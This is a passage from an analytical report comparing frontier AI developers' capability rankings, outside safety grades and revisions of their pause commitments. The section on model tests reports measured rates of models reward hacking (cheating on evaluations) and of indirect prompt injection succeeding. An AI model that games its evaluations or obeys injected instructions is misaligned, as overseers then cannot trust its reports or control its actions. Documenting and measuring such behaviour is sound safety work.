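| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
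| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 9 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 16 |

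By these scores, two companies led in September, and Google was level with the companies behind them. The Artificial Analysis index also ranked Meta third among developers in early September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Google. A June copy of the same ranking, in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), put Google's best model only 0.6 points above Alibaba's. Google may have recovered since, because it released several Gemini 4 models in the autumn. Still, the boundary between present leaders and possible successors is much less clear than the record of first places suggests.

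The best of the outsiders was about a point behind in July 2024, less than a point behind in July 2025 and 5 points behind in July 2026, so the outsiders have not been steadily catching up. Individual companies' positions have changed even more. Meta went from 1 point behind in July 2024 to almost 12 behind when it released Llama 4 the following April, and then recovered to 7. xAI was 0.6 points behind with Grok 4, 9 behind in April 2026 and 6 behind in August. If a company's position can change this much in a year or two, today's ranking is a poor guide to who will lead in 2035.

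Longer timelines also make the gap easier to close. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, Moonshot would have to improve by about 19 points to catch up within a year, more than a third faster than the leaders. To catch up over ten years, it would have to improve by only about 14.5 points a year, or 4% faster. Moonshot gained almost 17 points between July 2025 and July 2026, while the top score rose by 15. At those rates it would catch up in about three years, but this estimate is unreliable because the margins of error are larger than the difference between the two rates.

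### What protects the leaders

The leaders' most obvious protection is the cost of computing power, or *compute*. Matching an older frontier model takes much less compute than building a new one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5. DeepSeek used about a seventh as many for the first version of V4 Pro, which came out eight and a half months later and scored almost the same. Followers can therefore stay fairly close on a smaller budget, but this doesn't show that a smaller budget would be enough to take the lead.

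Compute is not enough by itself either. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about 3 points lower. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but if they are even roughly right, a rich newcomer can't take the lead just by buying more compute.

Revenue protects OpenAI and Anthropic better against start-ups than against big technology companies. They can spend it on the next model, while a start-up has to persuade investors to cover the same cost. Meta, however, can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits for as long as Zuckerberg wants to.

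Campos and Ace expected expertise to keep newcomers out for a couple of years. It may not protect the leaders for much longer than that, since xAI almost took the lead about two years after Musk founded it.

The leaders could become much harder to catch if AI starts to do a large share of AI research. A company with the best model could use it to build the next one before rivals had access to anything as good. Rivals can usually pay to use a model after its release, so the advantage would come mainly from the months before release. The outsiders' gap grew between July 2025 and July 2026, as we would expect if this had begun, but the growth is also within the range of ordinary variation.

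### What could unseat them

A new method could make the leaders' experience less valuable. The last big change in method was *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. OpenAI, already a leader, released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than OpenAI's first preview model but 3 points below the full o1.

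That episode suggests that a new method doesn't stay exclusive for long. An outsider that discovered the next one might lead for only a few months before the incumbents copied it, unless it kept the method secret. Even a few months would matter if the method was also what made AI dangerous.

This possibility deserves more weight on longer timelines than the record since 2023 suggests. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2045, the most likely explanation is that present methods stopped working well enough and somebody had to find new ones. The leaders' experience with present methods would help them least in that case. They kept improving over the past few years with methods they already knew, so those years may be a poor guide to how often the lead would change if progress were slower.

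A collapse in funding would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta, which have large profits from other businesses. It could leave Google in the lead, in which case no outsider would have taken over. Meta would also have a chance, particularly if Google's shareholders were less patient than Zuckerberg.

Cheaper chips might change the ranking of the top companies less than people expect, because the leaders could buy them too. They would mainly let more developers reach any given level of capability, which is a separate danger from a change of leader.

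Staff can also leave to found rivals. Anthropic took the lead about three years after its founders left OpenAI. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and it was nine months behind the frontier when it released its Inkling models in July 2026. Ten or twenty years would leave time for several more companies like these. They are probably less worrying than successors with no connection to today's leading companies, because their founders would have come from those companies.

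### Turnover in older industries

Nearly all the established companies in a technology industry can disappear within 20 years, as happened with disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen found that of the 17 companies making disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 companies had entered the industry, and 109 of those had also failed. Established companies were good at improving the drives their customers already wanted, but they often lost to newcomers when smaller drives opened up new markets.

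Losing 16 of 17 companies in 19 years works out to about 14% a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business each faced that risk independently, the chance that all three would fail or be sold within ten years would be about 46%. This probably overstates their risk, because the 14% figure covers the whole industry, not just its leaders. A sale can also leave the people and their work in place, as Google's purchase of DeepMind did.

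In web search, by contrast, Google took the lead in the early 2000s and has kept it since, helped by user data and by being the default search engine on many devices. AI companies have some of the same advantages, but business customers can switch to a better model fairly easily, which makes a lead harder to keep. On the other hand, very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas 129 could afford to start making disk drives.

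## Outside assessments of the leaders and their rivals

The argument against longer timelines depends on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google being more careful today than the organisations trailing them. Several outside groups now rate AI companies' safety practices or test how their models behave. Their results mostly support the claim for Anthropic and OpenAI, but conflict on Google.

### How the AI Safety Index works

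The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers whether a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them before release.
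- **Current harms** (9) covers safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, the company's record of incidents and the military use of its models.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers the published policies that tie dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research and support for outside researchers.
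- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers openness about how models should behave, incident reporting, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, news reports and the documents that companies publish with their models. They also sent each company a survey about matters it might not have made public, such as how it handles internal complaints. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

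Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between.

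All six domains count equally. A company that moved from a D to an A in information sharing would therefore gain half a point overall, even if it did nothing to keep a powerful system under control.

### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
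| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F |

The three current leaders average 2.32 and the other six companies average 0.75. These averages are close to the 2.3 and 0.8 used in the earlier worked example, in which a ten-year delay lowered expected care by 0.60 points if nobody improved. With the same 40% chance of a change of leader, expected care would fall by about 0.40 points if Meta took over and 0.80 if Mistral did.

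The existential-safety grades are the most relevant to catastrophe, but the leaders' advantage in them is harder to interpret. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The three scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. Such research could be very useful to whoever builds dangerous AI, but a company can publish a lot of it without slowing down. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

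Reviewers also criticised companies for marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. If that criticism is right, a change of leader would add little risk of catastrophe, however large the gap in overall grades. But the reviewers were discussing how companies test their models, and companies with similar tests could still differ in their willingness to stop.

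### How the grades have changed

The Future of Life Institute published its first *AI Safety Index* in late 2024, rating six companies. By July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places, and they have kept them since. According to the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), no company scored above a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition. The D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI received in July 2026 is therefore a small improvement.

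| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
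| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing, and its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C-. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, and the institute had just added indicators for serious incidents and military use to that domain.

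Those additions can't explain xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Judging by the letter grades, about three-quarters of its fall came from governance and information sharing. Failing to answer the survey probably lowers a company's grades most in these two domains, because nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing and completing the survey is itself an information-sharing indicator. Meta, which rose, and xAI were the only companies that changed whether they answered.

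Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also found that no procedure connected the danger thresholds in its framework to release decisions, so a model could cross a threshold without any consequences.

DeepSeek fell slightly further than xAI without changing how it responded to the survey. Its grades for risk assessment and governance both dropped from D to F, although reviewers found little to assess. They may simply have become stricter about silence as models became more capable. The panel also changed slightly, with six reviewers serving on both editions, two leaving and one joining.

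In December 2025 the institute saw promising signs that some lower-ranked companies might narrow the gap by the next edition. Meta did, but the gap widened overall. The leaders' average fell by 0.04 points, while the average of the five other companies that appeared in both editions fell by 0.24. In the worked example, every company had to improve by 0.06 points a year to cancel the effect of a change of leader. Over these seven months, only Meta improved. Seven months is a short time, though, and stricter marking could account for some of the decline.

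On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the July edition as its latest index, so the grades cover nothing companies did after 3 June.

### Whether founding missions predict the grades

The three companies whose founders talked early about catastrophe hold the top three places, and Anthropic, which made safety its main selling point, ranks first. Mistral ranks last, and the reviewers say its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

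xAI doesn't fit. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he started xAI. Mark Zuckerberg had called such warnings irresponsible. Anyone who ranked the two companies by their founders' statements would have put xAI well above Meta, yet Meta's score is twice as high. The reviewers noted that Musk had personally supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, while xAI was silent on most policy questions. A successor whose founder fears AI could therefore be less careful than one whose founder doesn't.

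The reviewers saw a similar gap at Google DeepMind between what Demis Hassabis conveys about AI risk and how Google acts politically. Hassabis still runs DeepMind but doesn't control its parent company. We can probably learn less about a company from its founder's beliefs once someone else makes its most important decisions.

The grades also follow capability quite closely. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores cover eight of the nine companies, and Meta is the only one whose safety rank differs from its capability rank by more than one place. A company with a very capable model has more dangers to test for and gets more attention from journalists and governments. This is another reason to think some of the leaders' care comes from being in front.

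But capability can't explain the whole gap in safety scores. Epoch scored Google's best model less than one point above Alibaba's and xAI's, yet Google's safety score was more than twice Alibaba's and three times xAI's. The rest of the gap may come from DeepMind's history or Google's longer experience with regulators.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the generally poor results on a lack of regulation, which let competition override precautions. That could explain why no company scores well, but it doesn't easily explain why American companies, which face much the same laws, range from a C+ to an F. Regulation may explain more about the Chinese companies' grades, since reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese rules.

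### What the index rewards

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company scores badly because it takes few precautions or because it doesn't describe the ones it takes. It also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. It doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, since they rarely disclose it.

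Meta got a D+ for governance, although reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, even though they had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Meta had described reasonable policies and then apparently acted against them, while the other three had published almost nothing. It is not obvious that an employee with a safety concern would be better off at Meta.

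Of the graded domains, current harms probably depends least on what companies choose to publish, because it draws heavily on benchmarks that outsiders run. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for it, one step below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got. Z.ai and Alibaba had both improved in this domain since December 2025, while their risk assessment grades had fallen to F, so much of their overall deficit may reflect missing documents. Mistral and xAI got an F even for current harms.

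For catastrophic risks, however, writing the document is often itself a precaution. If a company has never written down which capabilities would make it delay a release, it could still make a good decision under pressure, but its employees would have no agreed standard to hold it to. In the three domains most closely tied to catastrophe (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), the letter grades average about 1.9 for the present leaders and 0.3 for the others. This gap is as large as the one in the overall scores, so openness about other matters does not explain it.

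Richer companies can hire more people to write safety reports, which might also inflate the leaders' scores. Among the lower-ranked companies, though, wealth seems to make little difference. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but scored almost the same, and Meta could easily afford to produce as much documentation as Anthropic.

Mistral rejected the comparison, telling the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit because Mistral's models are open-weight, and a developer can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers or stop them from removing its safeguards. But a developer of open models can still protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer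 can't recall it. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the danger as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. It advocates for policies in several countries, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of AI companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Such views may well lower the grades in general, but they seem less likely to determine the order, since reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google for opposing AI safety laws and still placed them second and third.

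The reviewers scrutinized the companies unevenly in at least one case. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only against Anthropic. Anthropic still ranked first, but this probably lowered its rating a little.

Differences of a few hundredths of a point mean nothing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and gives no margin of error. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 points, which could happen if a few reviewers each lowered one grade by a single step.

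### Ratings that disagree

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' written safety frameworks, found a smaller difference between the leaders and their rivals. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI considered all five weak. Its founder, Siméon Campos, had argued in 2022 that OpenAI and DeepMind cared more about safety than Meta seemed to. He said Google scored comparatively low in the 2025 ratings because its policies contained few solid commitments, although it did some good safety research.

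The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, so the two ratings are not fully independent. Still, the institute's own reviewers gave Google and Meta similar grades in July 2026, a C and a C-. By either rating, replacing Google with Meta would make little difference on written commitments.

The leaders have even less of an advantage in openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about building and distributing their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fall in a middle group with Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which gets an F from the safety reviewers. Mistral and xAI are near the bottom.

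This is mostly because the transparency index covers different matters, such as training data, computing power and environmental effects. According to Stanford HAI, ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. A company could be secretive about its electricity use and still be very careful about biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's indicators are more relevant to the risk of catastrophe. Still, the transparency results show that a company that publishes a lot about safety isn't necessarily open in general.

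Anthropic had the highest grade for information sharing in the safety index and was the only company of the nine to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how its models should behave. But while Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports to the transparency index, Anthropic did not, and the researchers had to compile one for it, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

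Openness has also been unstable. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 out of 100 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators more demanding, so the companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. But the average score fell by only 18 points, compared with 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

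### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can test a model without relying on the company's own claims. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that safeguards against dangerous misuse held on the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested but failed on the Google and xAI models.

Tests of cheating divide the companies in a similar way. Models *reward hack* when they exploit a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan (2026) measured this for its Frontier Hazard Tracker and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models did it least often. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's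 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest chance of cheating, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Meta's model did much better than Google's Gemini, which tied with DeepSeek at 75%. Grok was at 78%.

These results matter for safety because a system that deceives its evaluators is hard to control. They are weaker evidence of a company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Customers don't want a model that fakes its work, so a company that cared only about revenue would also try to prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better results simply because they are better at training models.

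Google's models had the two best results on another Gray Swan test, of *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open models were generally more vulnerable, and attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Google's poor result on cheating came from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company's record on such tests could change with its next release.

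Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry. It runs private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control. Nvidia did very poorly on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership did not lead to favourable treatment.

How a company releases its models also affects their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The testers use closed models through the developer's service, with whatever protections it applies, but run open models without any safety filter. This reflects what a determined person could do, but it also means a low score may come from the decision to publish a model's weights, even if the developer trained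 the model carefully.

### Possible successors without a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose its companies mainly from an April 2026 ranking of models. It left out Moonshot, whose best model came closest to the two leading companies in Epoch's September scores. It also left out Thinking Machines, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have the money to attempt a frontier model. The average of 0.75 therefore covers only six companies, and the next leader may not be one of them.

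Some of the missing companies may be more careful than that average. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety frameworks. Five are the three present leaders plus Meta and xAI, and the other seven are Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Only two of the institute's six lower-ranked companies had published such a framework. If Microsoft or Amazon took the lead, it would at least have a written policy for its employees and critics to cite, which Mistral and DeepSeek lacked in July 2026.

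## Written safety commitments and how they were revised

A written safety policy offers little protection if the company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome to keep. By July 2026, the four companies with the highest safety grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all revised their policies. The Future of Life Institute found that each had weakened or voided a promise to pause. This record is the best support for the argument that the world would lose little if today's leaders fell behind.

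### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. Most frameworks have five parts, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has examples of each:

- **Capability threshold:** what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
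- **Evaluation:** the tests that indicate whether a model has crossed the threshold.
- **Required safeguard:** what the company must do if it has. For this threshold, Anthropic lists filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.
- **Decision-maker:** whoever judges whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, this is the chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.
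- **Exception:** the circumstances in which the company may go ahead anyway.

A company can loosen its framework at any of these points without changing its promise to stop. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, tightened this threshold by lowering the required harm to about that of COVID-19, but loosened it by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording reflected the threat better.

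Companies also reserve the right to change their own rules. METR compared an earlier set of safety frameworks and found that all twelve developers explained how they would update them, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The eight included the present leaders and Meta, but not xAI or Amazon.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic later gave up this promise, and PC Gamer then quoted the sentence in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

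For more than two years, Anthropic kept the promise but changed what it required. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its record of the policy's versions that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

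In May 2025, Anthropic decided that ASL-3, its third level of security, no longer had to keep out sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Each of these changes had a reasonable explanation, but a company that promises to stop until its safeguards are ready can weaken that promise by changing what counts as "ready".

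Anthropic dropped the main promise on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic would have had extra duties if the model could do all that work.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The protections that it believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are now recommendations for the industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research:

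- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

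Neither situation looks likely, because leads have typically lasted only weeks and even the highest-graded companies have no convincing plan for controlling very powerful systems. Anthropic has not promised to stop if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's safety level similarly depends on how far ahead it is.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. By July, the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Employees and critics can learn something about Anthropic's intentions from this statement, but it doesn't specify any event that would require the company to act.

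Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. For an ordinary model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. But if they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. In April, Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The 2026 revisions weakened the promise to stop but gave people outside management more say.

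*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. A commenter on the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reported that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

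### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred it from further developing any model that still posed a "Critical" risk after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) kept a version of this rule, under which OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. But it also added an exception that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

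Those conditions are stricter than they may sound, because OpenAI can't use the clause without saying so publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. But the minimum still depends on the least careful company with a dangerous model. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement with only slightly stronger ones. OpenAI presented the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

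An internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI on these decisions, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power.

The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing in such a case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, in the same week, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds and most of the text dated back to 2023. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reopened its rules just as they began to constrain it. Both may have acted in good faith, since companies wrote the early thresholds with little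 idea of what dangerous models would look like, and they learn most when one arrives. That is also when they learn how much they would have to give up to keep their commitments.

Google DeepMind hedged its promise from the start. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other measures such as running more precise tests. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. Anthropic made a similar change a year later.

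Google DeepMind's current text, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), adds a set of capability levels for Google to track and raises a security standard. Google said its recent revisions aimed to address risks in proportion to their severity. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the update an improvement overall, but found its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release without its executives' agreement.

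Meta's earlier framework required it to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold, which meant the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the threshold, so the definition itself contained the exception for competitors. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* adds loss of control over AI to the earlier risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. Meta described the new version as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The institute advised Meta to set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

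### Did all four weaken their promises?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the revisions a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks in general. This criticism fits Anthropic best because it replaced an unconditional promise with one that depends on its competitors.

OpenAI weakened its promise in 2025, but its rule about Critical models was still in force in August 2026. Google loosened a promise that had always allowed an alternative to pausing. Meta's case is the hardest to judge because its earlier promise applied only to dangers that no other model posed, and its new framework covers more risks.

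"Weakened or voided" is therefore broadly right, but it covers very different changes. Anthropic had promised the most, so it had the most to retract. Its overall safety score barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026, even though it rewrote the policy during that time. Either the reviewers gave it credit for other improvements, or the promise had never counted for much in their grades.

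All four companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, and the agreement made no exception for what competitors did. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by setting lenient ones.

### The case for a conditional promise

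Anthropic explained its revision as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops development alone may leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, it also told the press that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

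This defence and the argument against longer timelines both rest on the premise that the developers who would take the lead are less careful. Anyone who fears that a long delay would let them take over should also worry about a careful company falling behind on purpose. It would be odd to value Anthropic's lead because its rivals are worse, then condemn it for refusing to give up that lead. A critic who thinks the rivals are no worse can object to the revision more consistently, but has less reason to care who leads.

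Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can improve the others by example. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that the company in the lead has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei considers a complete stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

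Another part of the defence is that Anthropic replaced a promise it might not have kept with duties that outsiders can check. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report covering its models' dangers, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders would notice a missed report within months, but they couldn't test a promise to pause until pausing became expensive. If Anthropic argues that other companies pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them, and by April 2026 it had met two.

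The new duties have gaps. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information, although the Trust can now ask for one at other times. The published goals are "not hard commitments". More fundamentally, a company can describe a serious risk accurately and still take it. Reports reduce the danger only if they lead someone with power over the company, such as its board or a government, to intervene.

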